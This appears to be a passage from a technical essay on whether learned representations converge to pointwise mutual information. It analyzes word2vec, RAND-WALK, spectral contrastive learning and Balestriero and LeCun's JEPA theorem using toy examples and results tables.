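Huh and colleagues believe that their model "encapsulates essential aspects of complex real-world systems", and they give several reasons. The kind of learner it describes is common, since SimCLR for images and SimCSE for sentences both train with losses that PMI minimizes. Earlier theory and experiments suggest that practical contrastive and predictive learners pick up co-occurrence relations. Models trained only to generate text also capture statistical relations in other domains, including vision and protein folding. In their own color study, PMI between pixel colors gives roughly the same arrangement of colors as human perception and language models do.

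I would put the most weight on the color study, because it compares the PMI table itself with something else.

The choice of loss is weaker evidence, because SimCLR, unlike the idealized learner, does not pair observations from nearby moments. On the paper's website, Huh and colleagues are more cautious and call the analysis a starting point for a fuller theory.

The windowed definition has a precedent in vision research. In *Learning visual groups from co-occurrences in space and time*, Isola, Zoran and colleagues (2015) trained classifiers to predict whether two image patches were adjacent, whether two movie frames were 3 to 10 seconds apart, and whether two photographs were taken within 11 meters of each other. They noted that the classifier's output is closely related to PMI. When they used that output to judge whether two patches belonged to the same object, its average precision was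 0.80, compared with about 0.5 for guessing and 0.85 for a classifier trained on object labels. Co-occurrence therefore seems to be a good proxy for belonging to the same object, although simply comparing color histograms also scored 0.80.

The argument's implications for reality depend on what an event is. Huh and colleagues suggest the state of the world at some moment, but they also allow an event to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. They think this second reading may be closer to Plato, citing the scholar Nettleship's 1897 discussion of the cave. On that reading, the joint distribution of the indices is the platonic reality, and there is no hidden world for the networks to discover. This makes the argument less metaphysical, but something must still link the modalities, so that a picture of a star and a weight of 70 grams share an index.

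### The assumptions

The most important unstated assumption is that every modality uses the same window over the same events. Huh and colleagues define co-occurrence for one modality and say it can be defined analogously for the others, but they don't address whether T_window stays the same. If the weight learner used a window of two steps, its PMI values would be 0.451 for an event with itself, −0.146 for neighbors and −0.353 for opposites. No offset or change of scale turns these into the picture learner's values of 0.652, −0.223 and −0.734. Both learners would still find the ring, but its shape would differ between them.

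The 2015 experiments are weak evidence that this can matter in practice. When Isola and colleagues removed the color from one member of each pair, the patch classifier's average output fell from 0.819 to 0.382, while the photograph classifier's fell only from 0.550 to 0.520. The two classifiers differed in their inputs as well as their pairing rule, so the pairing rule may not explain the whole gap. Balestriero and LeCun explicitly assume a shared distribution of positive pairs in their theorem, and they say that real modalities do not meet this condition.

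| Assumption | Step it supports | Do the 2024 authors acknowledge it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The world consists of discrete events | 1, 5 | Yes; they suggest continuous and unbounded worlds as extensions |
| Observation functions are deterministic and bijective | 2, 5 | Yes; they say the argument strictly holds only in this case |
| Positive pairs are close in time and negatives are independent | 3, 4 | Yes, as a definition they adopt for simplicity |
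| One encoder embeds both members of a pair | 4 | Yes, as part of the learner's definition |
| Data, network capacity and optimization are sufficient | 4 | Yes |
| The world is smooth enough for inner products to equal PMI plus a constant | 4 | Yes; they call their condition "somewhat strict" and think it can probably be relaxed |
| Every two events sometimes co-occur, so PMI is finite | 4 | Only in an appendix, as part of the smoothness condition |
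| All modalities record events from the same distribution | 6 | Only implicitly, by describing a single world |
| All modalities use the same window over the same events | 6 | No |

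## Word embeddings as factorizations of the PMI matrix

*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) found PMI in word2vec, a popular program that learns vectors for words, ten years before Huh and colleagues proposed PMI as the kernel for every modality. Word2vec's theoretical optimum is PMI minus a constant, but real training usually ends well short of it.

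By then, PMI had long been used to study language. After Church and Hanks applied it to word association, other researchers built tables of PMI values, with a row for each word and a column for each context in which a word could occur. They treated two words as similar if their rows were similar, following the linguist Zellig Harris's 1954 idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. "Coffee" and "tea" count as similar if both occur near "cup" and "drink", even if they never occur together. Levy and Goldberg cite systematic comparisons in which PMI and a variant without negative values did best on a wide range of word-similarity tasks.

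### Where the shift by log k comes from

The word2vec method that Levy and Goldberg analyzed, skip-gram with negative sampling, learns two vectors for each vocabulary item. One represents it as a word, and the other represents it as a context, meaning a neighbor of some other word. For every word–context pair in the text, the program draws k random contexts as negatives, and it trains the inner product x of the word vector and the context vector with the binary NCE loss. The offset in the binary NCE optimum is the log of the ratio of positives to negatives. That ratio is 1 to k here, so the best inner product is

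x = PMI(w, c) − log k

where the probabilities in PMI are frequencies in the training text. With k = 5, the best score for "puerto" and "rico" falls from 10.03 to 8.42, and the best score for "of" and "and" falls from −3.71 to −5.32.

The standard program changes the offset in another way. It draws negatives in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, which makes rare words more common among the negatives. The optimum then contains an extra term, ¼ log P(c), so the offset varies with the context word. It is 2.3 higher for a context word that is 10,000 times as common as another. Levy and Goldberg used ordinary frequencies in their experiments, which avoids this problem.

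The derivation also assumes that every inner product can take any value independently of the others, which requires vectors with about as many dimensions as the table has independent rows. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, so their table had almost 36 billion entries. Two sets of 1,000-dimensional vectors contain only about 380 million adjustable numbers, so they can't match most entries exactly.

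### Pairs that never occur together

Most pairs of words never occur together in a given text, so their measured PMI is minus infinity. Adding a small artificial count to every pair removes the infinities but leaves a huge table with no empty cells. Setting the infinite entries to zero is simpler but inconsistent, because a pair that never occurs together then scores higher than two common words that occur together once. Levy and Goldberg preferred to replace every negative value with zero. Their shifted positive PMI is max(PMI − log k, 0). They argue that people easily think of positive associations, such as "Canada" and "snow", but rarely of negative ones, such as "Canada" and "desert".

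How serious a problem the infinities are depends on their cause. In *Word Embeddings as Statistical Estimators*, Dey, Singer and colleagues (2023) distinguish two cases. In a dense language, any two words would occur together in a long enough text, so zero counts only reflect a limited sample. In a sparse language, some pairs would never occur together, and no finite vectors could reach the optimum. Dey and colleagues mostly assume the dense case and treat the infinite entries as missing data to fill in. In their simulations, this estimated the true PMI about as accurately as word2vec did, and more accurately than cutting off the negative values. Huh and colleagues' convergence argument also needs the dense case, since it assumes that any two events sometimes co-occur.

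### How close trained vectors come to PMI

Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the two words on each side of a word as its contexts. With one negative sample per word-context pair, the objective was 31.4% away from its optimal value with 100 dimensions, 29.4% with 500 and 7.4% with 1,000.

They then compared word2vec with the shifted positive PMI table, both in full and compressed to 1,000 dimensions by singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the closest low-dimensional approximation in squared error. The best results over three values of k were:

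| Test | word2vec | Shifted positive PMI | Compressed by SVD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WordSim353 (correlation with human similarity ratings) | 0.666 | 0.687 | 0.691 |
| MEN (the same, with other word pairs) | 0.716 | 0.721 | 0.735 |
| Mixed analogies (accuracy) | 0.619 | 0.655 | 0.567 |
| Grammatical analogies (accuracy) | 0.627 | 0.466 | 0.448 |

The methods score about the same on word similarity, but word2vec does much better on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest". These analogies depend heavily on common words such as "the" and "will". Levy and Goldberg suspect that word2vec does better because it gives more weight to frequent pairs, while SVD weights every matrix cell equally.

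"Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization" reports that the full shifted positive PMI table comes within 0.00002% of the optimal loss when k = 15, but this appears to be wrong. No score in that table is below zero, so each negative example adds at least log 2 to the loss, and 15 of them add at least 10.4. Giving every pair a score of −log 15 would produce a loss of only 3.74 per positive example and its 15 negatives, and the optimal loss can't be higher than that. The table's loss should therefore be at least 178% above the optimum. So the reported figure is not evidence that a learner can ignore negative PMI values with little increase in loss.

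Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, later compared the vectors themselves. They trained word2vec on text8, a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia. Their settings should bring it as close as possible to factorizing PMI, and included one negative sample per pair, negatives drawn by ordinary word frequency, and 500 dimensions. They then tried to rebuild each word's vector from its row of the PMI table and the trained context vectors. For the 10,000 most common words, the correlation between rebuilt and real vectors averaged 0.643, which corresponds to only about 43% of the variance. "King" was one of the best cases, at 0.825. Some of the gap may be an artifact, since they set infinite PMI values to zero and the corpus was small.

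### Why a few hundred dimensions might be enough

A table with tens of thousands of rows could in principle need tens of thousands of dimensions. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, offered an explanation of why vectors with about 300 dimensions approximate PMI at all. In their model, a hidden vector c of length 1 represents what a text is currently about. It drifts slowly in d dimensions, and at each step the text emits a word w with probability

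P(w | c) = exp(⟨v_w, c⟩) / Z_c

where v_w is the word's own vector and Z_c makes the probabilities sum to one. Because c moves slowly, two neighboring words share nearly the same c. If Z_c is also close to a constant Z, then P(w, w′) is the average of exp(⟨v_w + v_w′, c⟩) over all directions of c, divided by Z². In many dimensions, that inner product has a nearly normal distribution with variance ‖v_w + v_w′‖² / d, and the average of its exponential is e raised to half the variance. Therefore

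log P(w, w′) ≈ ‖v_w + v_w′‖² / 2d − 2 log Z

log P(w) ≈ ‖v_w‖² / 2d − log Z

Subtracting log P(w) and log P(w′) from the first line leaves only the cross term:

PMI(w, w′) ≈ ⟨v_w, v_w′⟩ / d

A longer window only adds a constant. The model uses just one vector per word, so its ordinary kernel is PMI, up to scale and error. Like the idealized world of Huh and colleagues, the model has a hidden state that changes over time and produces the observations.

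The model assumes, rather than derives, the number of dimensions. The topic of a text can vary in only d independent directions, so the PMI table has the same limit. The model also assumes that word vectors point in all directions about equally, which keeps Z_c nearly constant. Arora and colleagues checked this on Wikipedia and found that Z_c mostly stayed within 10% of its average. The average error was 5% when they fitted vectors to the log probabilities of pairs, but 17% when they fitted them to PMI. The theory predicts a difference of this kind, because calculating PMI cancels most of the log probability but leaves the errors.

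Hashimoto, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2016) gave a related account in *Word Embeddings as Metric Recovery in Semantic Spaces*. As Arora and colleagues describe it, the random walk moves between the words themselves, which have fixed positions in a geometric space, and the probability of the next word depends on its squared distance from the last one. If this probability falls off like a bell curve, its logarithm is minus the squared distance, up to scale and a term for the starting word. The squared distance is ‖v_w‖² + ‖v_w′‖² − 2⟨v_w, v_w′⟩, so co-occurrence again gives inner products, apart from terms that belong to single words. Learning word vectors then amounts to recovering the words' positions from how often they occur together.

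Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object to both accounts. If word vectors pointed in all directions equally, the PMI table would have d equal eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia the eigenvalues vary widely. Arora and colleagues' own measurements give this objection some support. The typical singular value of their matrix of word vectors was about three times the smallest, so the corresponding eigenvalues of the kernel differ by nearly a factor of ten. Korchinski and colleagues also doubt that the geometry of the word space is independent of relations such as male–female, because the leading eigenvectors of the actual PMI table have meanings that track such relations.

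### Which approximation word2vec learns

Many different sets of 200-dimensional vectors approximate a PMI table, and Levy and Goldberg's derivation doesn't determine which one training will find. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this exactly for a close relative of word2vec. They approximated the loss near x = 0, where log(1 + e^(−x)) ≈ log 2 − x/2 + x²/8, and gave each word a single vector. Apart from constants and an overall factor of two, the pair (i, j) then contributes

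P(i, j)(x²/4 − x) + P(i)P(j)(x²/4 + x)

This is smallest at

x = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))]

which is the normalized co-occurrence matrix that already appeared in connection with the months. If the training weights also balance common and rare pairs, the whole loss becomes the squared distance between the kernel and this matrix. The best d-dimensional vectors consist of the matrix's top d eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, as long as those eigenvalues are positive.

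When the vectors start very small, the model learns these eigenvectors one after another. An eigenvector with eigenvalue λ takes an average time of roughly 1/λ, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. In the toy world, two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1.333 place the four events on a flat square. A third, with eigenvalue 0.371, buckles the square out of its plane and takes about three times as long to appear. A model with only two dimensions never learns it. On Wikipedia text, the first three directions the model learned corresponded to biography, government and geography.

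The matrix is close to PMI for weakly associated words, but much less so for strongly associated ones. Its entries equal 2 tanh(PMI/2), so they always lie between −2 and 2. "Puerto" and "rico" have a PMI of 10.03 and an entry of 1.9998, while a pair with a PMI of 5 has an entry of 1.97. Pairs that never occur together have an entry of −2 instead of minus infinity. This limit turns out to be useful. Karkada and colleagues trained 200-dimensional vectors on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and measured accuracy on a standard set of analogies:

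| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Their approximation of word2vec's loss | 65.1% |
| Direct factorization of the normalized matrix | 66.3% |
| Direct factorization of positive PMI | 50.6% |
| Direct factorization of PMI | 8.4% |

They explain that the region of low loss is extremely wide and shallow, so training stops far from the PMI table even though that table is the unrestricted minimum. Squared-error factorization of PMI does badly for another reason: the extreme values of rare pairs account for most of its loss.

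For the convergence claim, this means two word2vec models can be close to each other without either being close to PMI. The exact theory covers only an approximate loss, one set of vectors and a particular choice of weights. With general weights, finding the best low-dimensional approximation is computationally intractable in the worst case. The benchmark results are the main reason to think the theory describes the real program.

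### Analogies, months and years

If the leading eigenvectors determine the word vectors, a pattern in the co-occurrence matrix should predict a shape in the embedding. Korchinski and colleagues applied this to the best-known property of word vectors, that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". They describe each word by d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and assume that each attribute multiplies the density ratio of two words by its own factor. In the simplest version, the factor is 1 + s if the two words share the attribute's value and 1 − s if they don't, where s is the attribute's strength.

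Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute. The PMI table for all 2^d words therefore has rank at most d + 1. With eight attributes, for example, 256 words need only nine dimensions. Each word's vector is then a sum of contributions from its attributes, plus a constant, and the analogy holds exactly. Without the logarithm, combinations of attributes add further eigenvectors that can spoil the analogies as the dimension grows. On Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues also found that the log of the density ratio gave more accurate analogies than the ratio itself, although they had to add 0.01 to every ratio to avoid infinities. The logarithm makes a measurable difference here, unlike in the results for rings.

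Months and years need attributes that vary continuously. The rows of the months' table are shifted copies of one another. Karkada and colleagues (2026) called this pattern translation symmetry, which means that the association between two words depends only on the distance between them. The eigenvectors of any matrix with such rows are waves. A sine and a cosine with one cycle per year place the months on a circle, and waves with two cycles per year bend the circle into a saddle, much as the third eigenvector buckles the toy square. If association decays exponentially with distance, a wave with n cycles has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + (πnσ)²), where σ is the decay length in half-years. Slower waves therefore have larger amplitudes, which makes the circle the most visible feature.

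Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found this curve in Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020. It has kinks at the two world wars, which get so much coverage that they break the symmetry.

They compared these predictions with the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and found a similar loop and curve. The model also had features that the theory doesn't cover. It processes numbers digit by digit, so it gives similar vectors to 1735 and 1835. It places "May" correctly on the loop only when the prompt makes clear that the word means a month. Even for the word embeddings, the theory predicted the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes. Since Gemma is trained to predict text, the match in shape doesn't establish whether its kernel has PMI values.

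### Why the months keep their circle

Karkada and colleagues tested robustness by editing the co-occurrence table rather than the text, although they describe the edit as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. They set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if months were independent of each other, and left the months' associations with all other words unchanged. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, from a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still placed the months on a circle in the right order. The similarities between months came close to the original values that the edit had erased.

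A simple model shows how other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", can restore the circle. Suppose the time of year t is a hidden variable, and word i becomes more or less common around its own season t_i:

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − t_i)]

If words occur independently once t is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

where K measures the overlap between the two words' seasonal patterns. Every pair of seasonal words now carries information about the same cycle. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of such words, while the edit changes only 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the edit barely affects the leading eigenvectors, and these still contain the months' positions.

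Two further tests support this. The circle came back when Karkada and colleagues used only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, but not when they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead. Korchinski and colleagues give a similar explanation for why analogies survive the removal of pairs such as "king" and "queen". Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos had already found in 2020 that analogies survive when the sentences containing both words of a pair are removed.

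This robustness depends on the vectors having too few dimensions to reproduce the whole table. In the edited table, the PMI between any two months is zero. A learner whose kernel matched that table exactly would make all the months equally similar, and the circle would disappear. The compressed model keeps the circle because it fits those entries badly. Its kernel is arguably a better representation of the calendar, but it differs from the PMI kernel.

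### From words to other modalities

Levy and Goldberg's result is hard to read as a precedent for the PMI kernel, mainly because it uses two vectors per word. It describes the inner product of a word vector with a context vector, but people usually discard the context vectors and compare word vectors with each other. Karkada and colleagues show that, with enough dimensions and a suitable starting point, the word–word kernel is the matrix absolute value of the co-occurrence matrix. The kernel has the same eigenvectors as the co-occurrence matrix, but every negative eigenvalue becomes positive. The same algebra applies to the PMI matrix.

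For the toy world under law A, this change is harmless. Only the constant pattern has a negative eigenvalue, so flipping its sign adds 0.264 to every entry, and the kernel is still PMI plus a constant. But words seldom occur right next to themselves, so a better comparison is the same ring without the pairs of each moment with itself. With one negative per positive, the two kinds of similarity are then:

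| Pair | Word–context score (PMI) | Word–word similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An event with itself | −0.128 | 0.329 |
| An event with one of its neighbors | 0.182 | −0.182 |
| An event with the opposite event | −0.329 | 0.128 |

PMI makes neighbors the most similar pair and opposites the least similar, but the word vectors of opposites are more similar than those of neighbors, because events 1 and 3 both tend to occur with events 2 and 4. This is Harris's sense of similarity, in which "coffee" resembles "tea" because they share contexts. Like the toy example, the Wikipedia matrix has negative eigenvalues, and Karkada and colleagues found about as many of them as positive ones. A learner with a single encoder, like the one Huh and colleagues assume, can't reverse the order of similarity this way, but it can't reproduce the negative eigenvalues either.

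The explanations in terms of hidden variables carry over more easily because they don't depend on the observations being words. The drifting topic of Arora and colleagues and the time of year both serve as the event z. Photographs also vary with the season, so a model trained on images could plausibly learn a yearly loop for the same reason. But all the co-occurrence tables in this work come from text, mostly Wikipedia, and agreement between two models of the same text is a much weaker result than agreement between text and images.

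## The rival view that learners recover eigenvectors of the positive-pair graph

With a few hundred dimensions, word2vec ends up close to the leading eigenvectors of a co-occurrence matrix and far from the PMI table. In a rival account, those eigenvectors are the endpoint for words, images and every other modality. This account grew out of work on contrastive learning in 2021 and 2022, and Balestriero and LeCun turned it into a convergence theorem in October 2026.

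### Positive pairs as a graph

The positive-pair graph has a point for every possible input and a line between any two inputs that can form a positive pair. Each line's weight is the probability of that pair, P(a, b). *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the augmentation graph, because its positive pairs are two altered copies ("augmentations") of one image. Two very different images of French bulldogs may never form a positive pair, but a chain of intermediate bulldog images can connect them. Very few lines connect images of dogs to images of cats. Well-connected regions of the graph therefore tend to match categories.

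Spectral clustering, a much older technique, finds such regions from the eigenvectors of a normalized matrix with entries

M(a, b) = P(a, b) / √(P(a) P(b))

(The word2vec results used a different normalization.) M multiplies each eigenvector by its eigenvalue. In the toy world under law A, M has 0.48 for an event with itself, 0.20 for neighbors and 0.12 for opposites. Its eigenvectors are:

| Values for events 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Eigenvalue |
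| --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.36 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 0.36 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.20 |

The constant pattern carries no information. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.36 give the events the coordinates (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are the corners of a square in the right order. The last pattern separates odd events from even ones.

Nobody can list an eigenvector's value for every possible image, so HaoChen and colleagues designed a loss that lets a network compute the values. The spectral contrastive loss is

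L(f) = −2 E_pos[⟨f(a), f(b)⟩] + E_neg[⟨f(a), f(b)⟩²]

The derivation starts from the squared error of approximating M by inner products of vectors u_a, summed over all pairs. Substituting u_a = √P(a) f(a) and expanding the square gives L(f) plus a constant. The best k-dimensional approximation consists of the top k eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. With enough dimensions the fit is exact, and ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ equals the density ratio.

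HaoChen and colleagues also proved that a linear classifier works well on these vectors. If the number of dimensions k is at least twice the number of categories, the error is at most about α/ρ², ignoring logarithmic factors. Here α is the error rate of the best guess at an image's category from one altered copy, and ρ measures how many connections one must cut to split the graph into k/2 pieces. Stretching one coordinate doesn't affect this result, because a linear classifier can undo any invertible linear map, but it matters for the convergence claim because it changes the inner products and can change which items are neighbors.

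### What the leading eigenvectors are good for

Johnson and colleagues call the density ratio the positive-pair kernel. If both members of a pair are independent alterations of the same original, the ratio is always an exact inner product. The vector for an altered copy a has one coordinate for each original z, with the value P(a | z)√P(z) / P(a). PMI, the logarithm of this ratio, need not be an inner product.

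They then consider a random walk that moves from an altered image to an original that could have produced it, alters that original again, and repeats. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the features that change most slowly along the walk. If a feature has variance 1 and eigenvalue λ, its average squared change across a positive pair is 2 − 2λ. Under law A, this average is 1.28 for each coordinate of the square and 1.60 for the odd–even pattern.

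Suppose someone wants d features for predicting an unknown target with a linear function, and knows only that the target changes little across positive pairs. Johnson and colleagues prove that the top d eigenvectors minimize the worst-case squared error. The PMI argument includes no such justification for its own endpoint. However, the guarantee for the eigenvectors applies only to targets that change little across positive pairs. If the alterations used to make the pairs change a photograph's lighting, for example, the eigenvectors may be poor features for predicting the lighting.

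The two accounts can also describe the same network. On two small synthetic tasks, Johnson and colleagues trained contrastive models, including InfoNCE models, whose optimal scores are PMI plus an offset. They exponentiated the scores to get a kernel and took its principal components, which in theory are the eigenvectors. With enough tuning, the components approximated the eigenvectors well. The match got worse when they fixed the length of the vectors without an adjustable offset, reduced the output dimension, or used weaker alterations.

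### The theorem and its proof

Balestriero and LeCun extend the eigenvector account to several modalities. Their world is a finite set of events, and the theorem has four conditions:

1. Each modality m records events through an injective function g_m, meaning that different events never give the same observation.
2. All modalities draw their positive pairs from the same symmetric distribution π over pairs of events.
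3. Each learner minimizes E_π[ℓ(f(x), f(x′))] + Ω(f). The first term compares the vectors of a pair, and the second prevents collapse and depends only on the overall distribution of vectors. Rotating all the vectors changes neither term.
4. The minimizer is unique up to rotation.

Then a single embedding h* of the events exists such that every optimal encoder, in every modality, satisfies

f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m h*(z)

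where Q_m is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The proof reuses the relabeling step of the PMI argument. Since g_m keeps events distinct, encoders f correspond one to one with functions of events h(z) = f(g_m(z)), and f and h have the same loss. All modalities therefore share one training problem, and by condition 4 its solutions are rotations of one another.

This argument does not use eigenvectors. Binary NCE with a single encoder also satisfies condition 3, because its average over negative pairs depends only on the distribution of vectors. If inner products can equal PMI plus the offset, every optimal encoder has that kernel, so the optimal encoders are unique up to rotation. The PMI argument of Huh and colleagues is then a special case of the theorem, with a different h*.

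The eigenvectors enter through a separate proposition about one type of JEPA. Its loss is the squared distance between the two vectors of a pair, and its second term *whitens* the vectors: every coordinate must have mean 0 and variance 1, and different coordinates must be uncorrelated. Let μ_1 ≥ μ_2 ≥ … be the eigenvalues of M after the one for the constant pattern, and v_1, v_2, … the corresponding eigenvectors, scaled to length 1. If μ_k is strictly larger than μ_{k+1}, the optimal k-dimensional encoders are exactly the rotations of

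Φ(z) = (v_1(z), …, v_k(z)) / √P(z)

To see why, take one coordinate h_j. Because it has variance 1,

E_π[(h_j(z) − h_j(z′))²] = 2 − 2 E_π[h_j(z) h_j(z′)]

Minimizing the loss therefore means maximizing the correlation between the two members of a pair, summed over coordinates. By Ky Fan's theorem, this sum is at most μ_1 + … + μ_k, and it reaches that maximum only if the coordinates span the same space as eigenvectors for the k largest eigenvalues. Because μ_k > μ_{k+1}, there is only one such space. Any two whitened sets of coordinates for that space differ by a rotation, so the minimizer is unique up to rotation and condition 4 holds.

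With two dimensions and law A, the minimum loss is 2 × (0.64 + 0.64) = 2.56. The square reaches this minimum because neighbors make up 40% of pairs and have a squared distance of 4, while opposites make up 12% and have a squared distance of 8. If a learner replaced the second coordinate with the odd–even pattern, it would get another square, with event 4 opposite event 1 and a loss of 2.88.

The proposition covers fewer systems than the name JEPA suggests. It applies to systems that compare the two vectors directly, whereas JEPAs that serve as world models predict one vector from the other through a learned network, often with an action as an additional input. Two popular methods, VICReg and Barlow Twins, meet its conditions only in a limit where their penalties enforce exact whitening. Like the PMI derivation, the proposition assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization. Balestriero and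 LeCun say that none of their experiments exactly meets the theorem's conditions, and they give a separate bound on misalignment for modalities with different positive pairs.

### The two endpoints on the toy ring

The whitened endpoint depends strongly on the number of dimensions. A one-dimensional learner has no unique endpoint under law A, because the two largest eigenvalues are equal. One learner could separate events 1 and 2 from events 3 and 4, while another separates events 1 and 4 from events 2 and 3. Both reach the minimum loss of 1.28. The only rotation available in one dimension is a change of sign, which can't turn one solution into the other.

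Two dimensions give the flat square. With three dimensions, all four events are equally far apart and the ring disappears:

| Representation | Distance between neighbors | Distance between opposites | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PMI plus a constant | 1.32 | 1.67 | 1.26 |
| Density ratio, not whitened | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.13 |
| Whitened, two dimensions | 2.00 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Whitened, three dimensions | 2.83 | 2.83 | 1.00 |

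The ring disappears because whitening four events in three dimensions fixes their positions up to rotation. The inner product must be 1/P(z) − 1 = 3 for an event with itself and −1 for any two different events. These values don't depend on co-occurrence, so a world in which opposites occurred together most often would give the same arrangement.

The table also shows that the ring is lost because of whitening, not because the logarithm is absent. The unwhitened density ratio has no logarithm and still keeps the ring. It weights each pattern by its eigenvalue, so the odd–even pattern counts for less than the two that form the square. PMI's logarithm changes the weights but leaves them unequal, with corresponding eigenvalues of 1.386, 1.386 and 0.365. Whitening sets all the weights to 1, and the odd–even pattern then cancels the ring exactly.

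Real networks have far fewer dimensions than the world has events, so they won't reach this extreme. But a whitened learner still gives equal weight to every pattern it keeps and none to the rest, and the engineer's choice of dimension determines which patterns those are. A PMI learner with too few dimensions can also only approximate its target kernel, but that target doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

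Whitening also makes agreement easier because the whitened endpoint contains less information. When the weight learner's window grew from one step to two, its PMI table changed in a way that no offset or rescaling could undo. The longer window also lowers the eigenvalues of M from 0.36 and 0.20 to 0.22 and 0.14, but it doesn't change the eigenvectors or their order. Two whitened learners with these windows would therefore find identical squares in two dimensions. The PMI values can't be recovered from that square, although exponentiating the PMI table gives enough information to compute it.

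### Pairs that always show the same event

Balestriero and LeCun introduce their ideal positive pairs as two observations of one scene, such as two captions of a photograph. If a scene is an event, this is the same-state case behind Li's objection. M is then the identity matrix, so every whitened function of the event has zero loss. In the toy world, the correct square and the one with event 4 opposite event 1 would be equally good.

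The resulting ambiguity is very large. Li calculates that with 60 events and 8 dimensions, the optimal encoders form a 436-dimensional set, while the rotations of any single encoder form a 28-dimensional one. With k dimensions and at least 2k + 1 events, two optimal encoders can be uncorrelated. Their average squared distance is then 2k under every rotation, and no two optimal encoders can be farther apart once they are rotated to match as closely as possible. In a one-dimensional toy example, one learner could separate events 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, while another could separate events 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. Keeping every dimension makes the endpoint unique again, but only because whitening then makes all events equidistant.

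One reply is that the theorem's definitions allow π to be any symmetric distribution, including one that joins different events, and Balestriero and LeCun describe good pairs as observations of states "that the world itself relates". Under law A, 52% of pairs join different events, and the two-dimensional endpoint is unique. Li accepts this reading and does not call the theorem false, but replies that uniqueness is then a premise the experiments don't establish. The objection therefore counts more against the description of pairs as "two observations of one scene" than against the theorem. Such pairs can teach a learner to ignore a caption's wording, but they carry no information about which scenes resemble each other.

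Real captions may avoid this problem because they can be ambiguous. A short caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs, so it links different scenes even if each positive pair comes from a single scene. Li proves that the endpoint can again be unique when observations are ambiguous in this way, provided the matrix over observations has a gap between its eigenvalues. But this ambiguity violates the theorem's first condition, and captions may link scenes differently than photographs do.

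The PMI table is equally uninformative in this case, because its value is minus infinity for every two different events. Both accounts become informative again once a few pairs contain two different events. Suppose 1% of pairs come from law A and the rest contain the same event twice. M has the same eigenvectors as under law A alone, so the two-dimensional endpoint is still the correct square. PMI is −4.83 for neighbors and −5.34 for opposites, and the difference of 0.51 is also the same as under law A alone.

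Learning this from data would be much harder, though. Only about one pair in 190 joins different events, and the loss is 0.0256 for the correct square and 0.0288 for the wrong one. Experiments by Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is a practical concern. As they weakened the alterations in a task with handwritten digits, more eigenvalues approached 1 and they recovered fewer eigenvectors, even when they used the exact kernel instead of a trained model.

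### Gaussian regularization

The proposition also doesn't cover LeJEPA, the method that Balestriero and LeCun use in their experiments. LeJEPA pushes the whole distribution of the vectors toward a Gaussian, or bell curve, in every direction, instead of only whitening them. The paper assumes uniqueness under this penalty without proving it.

In *Good Views Are Not Enough*, Xu (2026) constructs worlds in which the assumption fails. The simplest has two scenes, each with two versions that differ in a detail such as lighting. The two members of a positive pair have related scenes but independent lighting. The eigenvalues are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, so a one-dimensional whitened learner would have a unique endpoint that depends only on the scene. Under a Gaussian penalty, an encoder that ignores lighting does badly because it outputs only two values, which are a poor match for a Gaussian. An encoder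 that outputs 0.1 and 1.3 for the two versions of one scene, and −0.1 and −1.3 for those of the other, matches much better. Its total loss is below 0.369, while every encoder that ignores lighting has a loss above 0.417.

Every optimal encoder in this world therefore records the lighting of at least one scene. Swapping the two values within that scene produces another optimal encoder that is not a rotation of the first. Two learners with the same data and loss could thus end up with different kernels.

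A second construction adds exact whitening in 512 dimensions, and every optimal encoder still keeps some irrelevant detail. The amount Xu can guarantee is tiny, just over 0.015% of the variance, and the world is artificial because two of its 513 scenes together have half the total probability. These results show that a gap between eigenvalues isn't enough to guarantee a unique endpoint once the penalty goes beyond whitening, but they don't show that LeJEPA fails in practice.

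Discarding the detail can also make predictions worse. Xu built a prediction task in which the next token depended twice as strongly on the detail as on the scene. A linear predictor averaged a loss of 0.674 nats per token on a whitened JEPA's output, and 0.387 on the output of a network that had learned to predict the next token. When the token did not depend on the detail, the JEPA did slightly better, although that comparison used only one trained encoder per method. This is consistent with the theorem of Johnson and colleagues, which guarantees good features only for targets that change little across positive pairs.

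## The view that useful representations need not capture PMI

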